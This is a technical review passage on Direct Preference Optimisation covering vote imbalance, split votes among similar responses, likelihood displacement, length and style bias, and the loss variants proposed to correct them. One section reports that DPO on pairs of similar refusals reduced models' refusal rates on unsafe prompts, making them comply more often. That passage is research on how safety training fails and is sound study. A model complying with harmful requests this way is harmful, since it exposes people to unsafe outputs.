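Without restrictions, these numbers could fit all the votes by themselves, and the language model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only combinations of $\delta$ for which adding them to the true rewards would, to a first approximation, leave the RLHF solution unchanged. After training, the developer keeps only the model.

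In the three-response example, this restriction requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same $\delta$. The auxiliary numbers can then account for how far response 3 lies below the other two, and θ only has to fit the difference between responses 1 and 2. That difference is −1, so 2θ = −1 and θ = −0.50. AuxDPO now fits every comparison exactly, so it reaches the same answer with both sets of counts.

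AuxDPO's guarantee relies on approximations that hold when β is large and the model stays close to the reference. They are rough even in this small example. Maximising the penalised RLHF objective exactly at β = 1 gives θ of about −1.0 and an expected reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far. The approximations are less justified at the smaller β values common in practice.

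On language models, AuxDPO did better than DPO in every main comparison. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU-Pro, which contains difficult multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2, which contains preference pairs. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was narrower when the training data came from part of MMLU-Pro, where DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. On RewardBench 2, training the smallest model on UltraFeedback reduced its accuracy by about 8% with DPO and raised it by about 18% with AuxDPO. IPO beat AuxDPO in one case, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

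These experiments never vary the comparison counts, so they don't show that AuxDPO helps by correcting an imbalance. The extra numbers might also compensate for unusual or wrong labels. Runs that trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights support the theory better. AuxDPO had a clear advantage in those runs, as one would expect if the problem comes from a model's limited ability to fit all comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the software reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the graphics processors with AuxDPO, compared with 26 GiB with DPO.

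### When similar alternatives split the vote

Counts can also mislead within a single question when judges choose among more than two responses. DPO extends to such data with a loss that raises the probability of the chosen response relative to all the others. This extension assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are available.

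*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) explains why that assumption fails for text. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% another, and that nobody cares which message of their preferred kind they get. If everyone chooses from two messages of the first kind and one of the second, the majority splits its votes, and the three messages receive 30%, 30% and 40%. To match these shares, a reward function must score the second kind higher by $\log(0.4/0.3)$, or about 0.29. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds in favour of a message of the second kind by about 18. With one message of each kind, the vote is 60 to 40 and DPO correctly favours the first kind.

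The failure depends on which alternatives the reference model tends to write. Let $\zeta$ be the share of its messages that are of the first kind, and let each question offer $k$ messages drawn from it. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, DPO drives the first kind to extinction if the share of people who prefer it is below

$$\frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

For $k = 2$ this threshold is always one half, so the majority wins. If the reference model writes the first kind 80% of the time, the threshold is 60% for three alternatives and 66% for four. A reference model that already favours the popular kind therefore makes the failure more likely, because the majority can split among more near-duplicates. The outcome is nearly certain partly because the KL penalty in the proof fades as the dataset grows. With a fixed β, the model would still favour the wrong kind,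 but less strongly.

Ordinary DPO avoids the problem when judges choose between two alternatives, but it may not when the pairs come from larger choices. A developer might record only each judge's favourite among the three messages and pair it with each of the others. The message of the second kind would then beat a given message of the first kind 40 times for every 30 times it loses, so the pairs would still show the wrong preference. Recording each judge's full ranking would avoid this, because 60% of judges would rank the message of the second kind last.

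Xu and colleagues tested the effect on a reward model rather than on DPO. They collected answers to one factual question from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used GPT-4 to simulate judges who preferred GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases when trained on pairs, but in fewer than 50%, worse than guessing, when trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The vote is again split, because the three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the preferences, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer keeps 30%.

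### Reweighting the comparisons

The simplest way to correct unequal counts is to give rare kinds of pair more weight in the loss than common ones. In the three-response example, a weight of 0.1 on each comparison of responses 1 and 3 makes the effective counts equal and restores the expected reward of 1.17. But equal counts have no special status in the theory. Reaching AuxDPO's θ of −0.50 by weighting alone would require giving the comparisons of responses 2 and 3 about 1.4 times the total weight of those of 1 and 3, and a developer would not know that ratio in advance.

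Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of such weights on a language model. Their models read messages from patients and list the topics in each message, giving every topic a code, a more specific sub-code and the supporting words. The rarest of the eight codes occurs 108 times and the most common 671 times. The researchers weighted each example by the smoothed inverse frequency of its rarest code. Without the smoothing, an example containing the rarest code would count about six times as much as one containing only the most common code.

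They report results as F1, a score that combines how many of the model's labels are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding the weights and changing nothing else gave these results:

| Training | Code F1 | Sub-code F1 | Text span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.97 | 71.96 | 84.80 |
| SFT, then DPO | 70.24 | 64.44 | 83.27 |
| SFT, then DPO with frequency weights | 72.43 | 67.52 | 84.10 |

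This comparison isolates the weighting and shows a modest benefit. The weights recovered about a third of what DPO had lost on codes, but the model remained worse than before DPO. A different addition, which stops the probability of the chosen output from falling too far, raised the code score to 77.88 without any frequency weights, so unequal counts were not the main cause of the damage. The full method, which combines both additions with extra weight on the most important tokens, reached 81.40. Its gains over SFT were not always larger for rarer codes. The rarest code improved by only 3 points, and another uncommon one got worse by 5.

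Arcan (2026), in *From Baselines to Preferences*, found a larger but less consistent effect. The task was to sort interview transcripts into four classes that combine signs of anxiety and depression. Arcan ran DPO with and without rebalancing the classes, four times per setting. The main measure was macro-F1, which here runs from 0 to 1 and counts every class equally, however rare. With QLoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights on top of a compressed model, rebalancing raised the average from 0.190 to 0.295. With LoRA, which leaves the main model uncompressed, the average rose only from 0.196 to 0.213.

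The best rebalanced DPO run scored 0.349, close to the best run with SFT alone (0.340) and to BERT (0.352), a much older and smaller kind of model. Rebalancing corrected a weakness of DPO but did not make it clearly better than either. It also helped ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model, but did not change KTO's score of 0.120. KTO's average recall across the four classes was 0.25, which is what a model gets by giving every transcript the same label.

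Arcan's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pair counts from the effect of a one-sided attribute. In a classification task, the correct label is the chosen response, so the label of a common class is chosen more often. Rebalancing the classes therefore changes both the number of pairs per class and how often each label is chosen. This is less of a problem for the patient messages, because the chosen and rejected outputs share most of their labels.

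Other weighting schemes ignore frequency. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on a portion of the human labels, used it to label the remaining pairs, and weighted each pair by the small model's confidence. If the small model scores the two responses $\Delta$ points apart, the weight is $2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$, which is 0 for a tie and approaches 1 for a large gap. They measured success by how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above the SFT model's.

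The advantage over DPO varied with the mix of preferences in the data. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the method used 30% of the human labels and DPO used all of them. The method scored 72.0% against DPO's 65.7% on harmlessness pairs, 70.8% against 58.5% on helpfulness pairs, and 75.2% against 72.7% on both together. On an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the method also scored higher than DPO on each kind of pair separately, but on the combined data it scored 69.9% against DPO's 71.9%. The method differs from DPO in both the source of the labels and the weights, so these results don't isolate the effect of the counts.

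Confidence weights don't reliably correct an imbalance, because a common kind of comparison may also be an easy one. Suppose that in the three-response example an annotator knew the true rewards and always labelled the better response as chosen. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would get the same weight, 0.46, as comparisons of responses 1 and 3, so the second group would still outweigh the first by ten to one. At β = 1, DPO would settle at θ = 0.90, further in the wrong direction than without the annotator, and the expected reward would fall to about 0.85.

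## Why training can lower the probability of the preferred answer

In the three-response example, training on a common comparison lowered the probability of the best answer because all the responses depended on one parameter. Similarly, training on a single pair can lower the probability of that pair's chosen response. This is called likelihood displacement, and it can happen even when the label is correct, the annotators agree and there is plenty of data.

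Training can lower the probability of the chosen response because the DPO loss depends on the two responses only through their margin. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training makes the chosen response ten times more probable and the rejected one ten times less probable. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489. It falls to the same value if the chosen response becomes ten times less probable and the rejected one a thousand times less probable. In that second case, other responses must gain the probability that these two give up, since probabilities sum to one, and the DPO loss does not directly constrain which responses gain it.

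### Equal pushes and unequal pushes

Some papers describe DPO's pushes on the two responses as equal, and others describe the push on the rejected response as stronger. Both descriptions are correct, but they use different units. Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the trained model's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $s$ for the pair's weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log P_w} = -\beta s, \quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log P_l} = \beta s, \qquad\quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_w} = -\frac{\beta s}{P_w}, \quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_l} = \frac{\beta s}{P_l}$$

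The DPO loss has equal and opposite gradients with respect to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but its gradient with respect to the probabilities themselves is larger in magnitude for the less likely response. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that already prefers the chosen response, with $P_w = 0.10$ and $P_l = 0.02$. The gradient for the rejected response is then five times as large as the gradient for the chosen one. This imbalance grows as the model becomes more confident in its preference.

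Chen and colleagues infer that DPO mostly teaches a model to avoid bad answers rather than to produce good ones. The fivefold figure doesn't establish this by itself, because it measures how much the loss would change per unit of probability, not how far each probability moves. If a training step changes both probabilities by 1% of their value, the probability of the chosen response rises from 0.10 to 0.101 and that of the rejected response falls from 0.02 to 0.0198, so the chosen response's probability moves five times as far. A better argument for the same conclusion is that a probability can't rise above 1 but can keep shrinking towards zero. In this example, raising the chosen response's probability can add at most ln 10, or about 2.3, to the difference in log-probabilities, while lowering the rejected response's probability can add any amount.

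The probability of the chosen response, $P_w$, falls only if the update that lowers the rejected response's score also affects the chosen response, through parameters they share. In a model that could adjust each response's score separately, a step on this pair would always raise $P_w$, whatever the ratio of the two probabilities, so gradient imbalance doesn't explain displacement either.

### Responses that appear only on the rejected side

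When votes are mixed, a response that loses some comparisons wins others, and the wins stop its probability from falling indefinitely. In one-sided data, a kind of response that appears only as rejected has no wins to offset its losses, so every pair that contains it lowers its probability.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analysed the extreme case, in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set the probability of each response separately. They proved that the DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response approaches zero, as long as every chosen response keeps some probability above zero, however small. β affects only how fast training approaches such a solution, as it does whenever labels are unanimous.

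This requirement is weak. Suppose a reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 10%, the rejected response 2%, and all other responses combined 88%. The table compares two trained models at β = 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 98% | 0.01% | about 2% | 0.384 |
| Second model | 0.1% | $10^{-40}$ | 99.9% | 0.0002 |

The second model has a far lower loss, even though it almost never writes the answer the judges preferred. Nearly all of its output is text that was not part of any comparison.

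Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumptions are more realistic than they look, because most pairs have only one or a few labels and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. Delta learning with a large and a small model fits these conditions fairly well. But the theorem only describes which models have the lowest possible loss. These include both good and bad models, and which one training reaches depends on the path it takes.

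To study how probabilities change during training, Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple model that ignores word order and gives each word one adjustable score. If the chosen response is "the answer is no" and the rejected one is "the answer is never", the first three words cancel out of the margin, so training can only raise the score of "no" and lower that of "never". The response that gains most is "no no no no", because it contains the favoured word four times. Fisch and colleagues proved that an upper limit on the probability of the chosen response falls with every step, so the probability itself must eventually fall. This happens faster when the two responses share more words. Real language models take word order into account, so the analysis illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how they will behave.

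In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring result from a small simulation. They trained a model on 20 prompts with 20 possible responses each, and removed up to 40% of the prompt–response combinations from the data. The model did not appear to drift towards the missing combinations, and they suspect that the problem is confined to extreme cases. However, each response in their simulation tends to beat those further from the ideal answer and lose to those nearer to it. Most responses are therefore preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

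### Why similar responses fall together

The most detailed experiments on displacement come from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, interference between many examples, or the SFT stage. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues reduced the task to a single prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token at the start and at its lowest point.

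| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", also a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", also variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", also variants of "sure" |

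The displacement was harmless in the first and fourth rows because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. In the other rows, where the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, some of the probability went to answers that mean the opposite. The results were similar without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

Training can lower the probability of the preferred answer because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and scores a possible next token by multiplying its vector by another vector that summarises the text so far. A DPO step moves the summary in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, and that the vectors, with invented numbers, are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The step then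 moves the summary in the direction (1, 1), which leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" and raises that of "Yes". If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Never" and 5% on "Yes", a move of twice this difference leaves 24% on "No", 0.05% on "Never" and 76% on "Yes". The loss has improved because the odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 8.5 to about 460, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

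"No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes most of what they share. The remaining vector may have little to do with the chosen answer.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal summary vectors over all the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

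$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where the first term multiplies the two sums together and the second is the squared length of $H_w$. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen responses lost, and in the groups with low scores the chosen responses became more probable. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final summary vectors, did not predict displacement.

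The score also depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the products between summary vectors are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Displacement may therefore be more likely when the rejected responses are usually longer, apart from any effect of what the model learns about length itself.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

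Razin and colleagues then tested a case in which displacement could cause harm. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two responses per prompt. A judge model classified the responses as refusals or non-refusals, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one.

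The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models already refused most of these requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. Training on these pairs lowered the probability of both refusals, and some of that probability shifted to answers that comply.

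Training reduced the refusal rate even though refusals never lost to non-refusals in these data, because most of the pairs compared one refusal with another. Separate runs on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals both reduced the rate. Anyone who checked this dataset for one-sided attributes by simply counting labels would therefore have wrongly predicted a model that refuses too much.

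Filtering out pairs with similar responses fixed the problem. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, training raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more than that, training lowered the refusal rate again. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so a developer might get much of the benefit just by discarding pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models also avoided the drop, without any filtering.

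Later work supports parts of this account. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback and found that the average probability of chosen responses also fell on held-out test data. They also found that, for 71.4% of test pairs, a small training step that raises the probability of the rejected response would raise that of the chosen one too. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response, so for these pairs it lowers that of the chosen response as well.

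The drop in refusals does not seem to be a general result of safety training with DPO. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs in which the chosen response to each unsafe request was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. Ordinary DPO increased the share of safe responses on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, from 80.5% to 84.0% for Qwen2-7B, from 47.1% to 70.3% for Mistral-7B and from 67.5% to 78.9% for Vicuna-7B. This fits the similarity account, which predicts trouble mainly when the two responses are alike. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

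### Adding a likelihood term

Filtering discards most of the data, so other remedies change the loss. The most direct is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The loss now rises if the chosen response loses probability, even when the margin is unchanged. The gradient with respect to the chosen response's log-probability grows in size from $\beta s$ to $\beta s + \lambda$, while the gradient for the rejected response stays at $\beta s$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the chosen response's gradient is twice as large as the rejected response's at the start of training, when $s$ is 0.5, and six times as large once $s$ has fallen to 0.1. So as the model learns a pair, training on that pair gradually becomes imitation of the chosen response.

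In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. A similar safeguard helped Fodeh and colleagues in their work on patient messages.

The likelihood term isn't a reliable fix, though. Zhao and colleagues tested CPO, a variant of DPO that combines a likelihood term with a preference loss. On StrongReject it did about as well as DPO for Qwen2-7B (83.7% against 84.0%) but much worse for Mistral-7B (51.4% against 70.3%) and Vicuna-7B (70.8% against 78.9%). CPO also drops the reference model, so the likelihood term may not be the cause. A more basic drawback is that the term trains the model to imitate every chosen response, including poor ones that beat something worse and ones preferred through a labelling error.

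Fisch and colleagues avoid this drawback with a related addition, a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained model. This amounts to applying the likelihood term to text generated by the reference model. It discourages the trained model from giving very low probability to any kind of answer that the reference model often generates, whether or not the data contain it.

### Changing the balance between the two pushes

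Four other methods keep the form of the DPO loss but multiply the two implicit rewards by different factors.

**DPO-Shift** multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected response by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - f\, \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Yang and colleagues proved that after one step of this method, the chosen response's log-probability differs from its value after one DPO step by an amount proportional to $1-f$. It is higher than under DPO when the probabilities of the two responses tend to rise and fall together, as they do for most pairs in UltraFeedback. The margin between the responses is usually smaller, however, so a low $f$ weakens what the model learns from the comparison.

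With DPO-Shift at $f = 0.95$, perplexity on chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so each token of the chosen responses was, on average, about four times as probable as under DPO. The answers hardly improved. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 at this setting and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with both. The best of the settings tried reached 6.74 and 7.04, but at $f = 0.5$ both models did clearly worse than with DPO. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift consistently won direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1, but they had told the judge to consider closeness to a reference answer, which favours a method that stays near the chosen responses.

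**Balanced-DPO**, from Ma and colleagues, sets the factors from the model's own log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\lambda_w \hat r(x,y_w) - (1-\lambda_w)\, \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \lambda_w = \frac{\log P_l}{\log P_w + \log P_l}$$

The more probable response gets the larger factor. On a public safety dataset, training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model this way instead of with DPO raised its helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and reduced its harm score from −1.94 to −4.13 (lower is better). On Anthropic's dialogues, helpfulness rose only slightly, from 1.38 to 1.45, while harm fell from −2.98 to −3.81.

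The method also roughly halves β, because its two factors add up to 1 whereas DPO's add up to 2, and this may account for some of the improvement. It doesn't rule out displacement either. Substituting $\lambda_w$ into the loss shows that, for a given reference model, the margin depends only on the ratio of $\log P_l$ to $\log P_w$. The loss therefore still decreases if the chosen response's log-probability falls from −100 to −150 while the rejected one's falls from −100 to −200.

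Ma and colleagues also tried simpler variants. The best of these in their simulation had a reward of 5.40, compared with 4.28 for DPO, but on real data it made training unstable and scored slightly below DPO.

**AdaDPO** aims for exact balance in probabilities. It leaves the factor for the rejected response at β and sets the factor for the chosen one to

$$\beta_w = \beta \cdot \frac{P_w / R_w}{P_l / R_l}$$

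where $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the reference model's probabilities. Training treats this ratio as a constant when it computes the gradient. In the example of 0.10 and 0.02, with equal reference probabilities, $\beta_w$ is five times β, which cancels the fivefold imbalance. For stability, the practical version computes the ratio from per-token averages and caps it at 2.

Chen and colleagues compared AdaDPO with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 16 combinations of β and learning rate. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, AdaDPO had the higher length-corrected win rate in 13 of the 16. Its best result was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO, but that gap is about the size of the reported standard deviation (1.8 points). AdaDPO had no advantage on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions (41.5% against 42.9% for DPO), or on MT-Bench (8.03 against 8.01). In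 one set of runs, raising the cap to 10, which brings the method closer to exact balance, cut the win rate from 44.2% to 34.9%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether AdaDPO reduces displacement.

**B-DPO**, the method of Zhao and colleagues, has a similar name to Balanced-DPO but a different purpose. It tries to balance how well the model has grasped the two responses. As a measure of this, it uses the mutual information $I$ between prompt and response, estimated as the amount by which the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each token. The factors are

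$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\, I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\, I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}$$

with α = 1.5, so the response with the higher mutual information gets the weaker push. A further correction keeps the overall weight of each pair the same as in DPO.

On StrongReject, B-DPO increased the share of safe responses from DPO's 84.0% to 92.0% for Qwen2-7B, from 70.3% to 73.5% for Mistral-7B and from 78.9% to 85.6% for Vicuna-7B. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. For Qwen2-7B, the share was 85.3% with the factors alone and 86.6% with the correction alone, so most of the gain came from combining them. The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so a model's score would not fall if it also refused harmless ones.

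The next table shows how strongly each method pushes on the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The last column uses $P_w = 0.10$ and $P_l = 0.02$, with equal reference probabilities.

| Method | Chosen : rejected | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| DPO-Shift | 1 : $f$ | 1.05 : 1 at $f = 0.95$ |
| Balanced-DPO | $\log P_l : \log P_w$ | 1.7 : 1 |
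| AdaDPO | $P_w/R_w : P_l/R_l$ | 5 : 1, or 2 : 1 with the cap |
| B-DPO | $I_l^{1.5} : I_w^{1.5}$ | 1 : 2.8 if $I_w$ is twice $I_l$ |

B-DPO often works in the opposite direction from the other methods. Zhao and colleagues found that, for unsafe requests, mutual information was usually higher for the safe, chosen response. B-DPO therefore weakens the push towards that response and strengthens the push against the unsafe one. This should be dangerous by the reasoning behind DPO-Shift. When Yang and colleagues set $f$ to 1.05 on UltraFeedback, the model soon produced unreadable text.

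The type of pair may explain the difference. According to Yang and colleagues, a value of $f$ above 1 could help if the two responses were so dissimilar that pushing one down pushed the other up. A safe and an unsafe response are more likely to differ this much than two models' answers to an ordinary question. Nobody has checked this directly, since Zhao and colleagues don't report what happened to the probability of the chosen responses. If this explanation is right, no single balance between the two pushes suits every dataset, and a developer should measure how similar the responses in each pair are before choosing a remedy.

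### Does the quality of the chosen response matter more?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that better chosen responses consistently improve the trained model, whatever the quality of the rejected ones, while the quality of the rejected responses has a fairly limited effect. This is surprising if the push against rejected responses dominates DPO, since one might then expect their quality to matter most. It also seems to conflict with delta learning, which relies on the contrast within a pair.

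The conflict with delta learning depends partly on what an experiment varies. Replacing the chosen response with a better one, while keeping the rejected one, raises the quality of the chosen response and also widens the contrast between the two, so both views predict an improvement.

The displacement results are also compatible with the finding, but they limit it. In the refusal experiment, many of the chosen responses were good refusals, yet training on them still made the models less safe. The cause was the similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, which is separate from their quality. A rejected response can get much worse without affecting displacement if its similarity to the chosen one stays the same. Training on two excellent but nearly identical answers can therefore do more damage than training on a good answer paired with a bad one.

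The finding should hold most strongly for losses with a likelihood term, because these train the model directly to imitate the chosen response. Under plain DPO, a good chosen response helps only if training raises its probability or that of similar answers. A developer who can improve only one side of the data should probably improve the chosen responses, but should first remove pairs whose two responses are nearly interchangeable.

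## Length, formatting and other features that mark the winning answer

Discarding pairs of near-identical responses can leave pairs in which the chosen response is usually the longer one, or the one with headings and bullet points. DPO can then lower its loss by making the model write longer answers or more bullet points. The labels record which response won but not why, so DPO does not distinguish quality from other features that predict the winner.

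The formula for mixed votes gives the size of the effect. Suppose that judges who see two equally good answers pick the one with a certain feature 73% of the time. The odds are 2.7 to 1, a log-odds of 1. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the model's odds in favour of the feature by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

The length bias can be even stronger when different models write the two responses. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, when a large Qwen3 model writes the chosen responses and a small one writes the rejected responses, the chosen response is longer in about 82% of pairs, typically by more than 500 characters. The figure is 87% for two sizes of Gemma 2 and 44% to 48% for Olmo 2 models, but training on data from one Olmo 2 pairing still produced a poor model. Stylistic habits such as bold type can distinguish chosen from rejected answers even when length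 does not.

### Why length has a further role

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$. Suppose training makes every token 1% more probable and β is 0.1. A response of 100 tokens then gains an implicit reward of about 0.1, and one of 300 tokens gains about 0.3. The margin is therefore about 0.2 if the longer response is the chosen one and −0.2 if the shorter one is, although the model has learned nothing about the difference between the two.

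*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of length in DPO. The chosen responses were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogues and 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries. Yet after DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long, and smaller values of β gave longer answers. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation on the trained models' own answers. The length bias therefore appeared mainly outside the range of the data, where the DPO loss constrains the model least.

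Their remedy, R-DPO, subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The usual derivation then gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin. A pair whose chosen response is longer gets a positive offset, which reduces its weight in training. A pair whose chosen response is shorter gets more weight. On Anthropic's dialogues, R-DPO beat DPO by close to 20% in win rate when Park and colleagues compared settings that produced answers of similar length.

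Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attributed DPO's length bias to its sum over tokens as well as to the data. They considered two ways to correct the sum. Length normalisation divides each response's sum by its number of tokens, then multiplies both averages by the mean length of the two responses to restore the scale. SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one has, and adds up only those. They preferred SamPO, arguing that averaging hides the variation between tokens.

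Lu and colleagues also argue that pairs with long chosen responses contribute more to the gradient. This is plausible at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5 and a longer response adds more terms. Later, a larger margin lowers the pair's weight, which counteracts this effect. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length and reports that its variant shortened answers by 10% to 40%.

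Neither SamPO nor length normalisation changes what the judges preferred. If they preferred longer answers, a model can still learn that preference from equal numbers of tokens. Length normalisation also doesn't correct for bold type or other stylistic features.

### Giving the bias its own parameter

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, propose a correction for any attribute that a developer can name and detect in a response. Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ has the attribute and 0 otherwise. They assume that annotator $k$ judges each response by its true reward plus a personal bias $\theta_k$ whenever the attribute is present. The loss of bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) follows:

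$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m + \theta_k\,[\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

Training adjusts the biases together with the language model. The bias term is part of the predicted vote but not of the language model, so it can account for an annotator's preference without changing what the model writes. If every $\theta_k$ is zero, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

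The term works by changing the weight of each pair. Suppose that θ is 1 and the margin is still zero:

| Which response has the attribute | Weight under DPO | Weight under BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Both or neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The model learns more from a pair when the response without the attribute wins. Such a win is stronger evidence of quality, because bias alone could explain a win for the response with the attribute.

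R-DPO has the same form, with the token count as the attribute. In R-DPO the developer fixes α in advance, whereas BA-DPO estimates θ from the votes.

The simplest version of BA-DPO uses one θ for all annotators and can be used without knowing who cast each vote. A second version has a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator. Giving every annotator an independent θ works badly because each parameter learns only from its own annotator's votes, so the average θ rises slowly and the language model learns much of the bias in the meantime. In one experiment with 227 annotators, independent θs removed 17% of the length that DPO had added, compared with 51% for a single θ.

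### Signatures with a known bias

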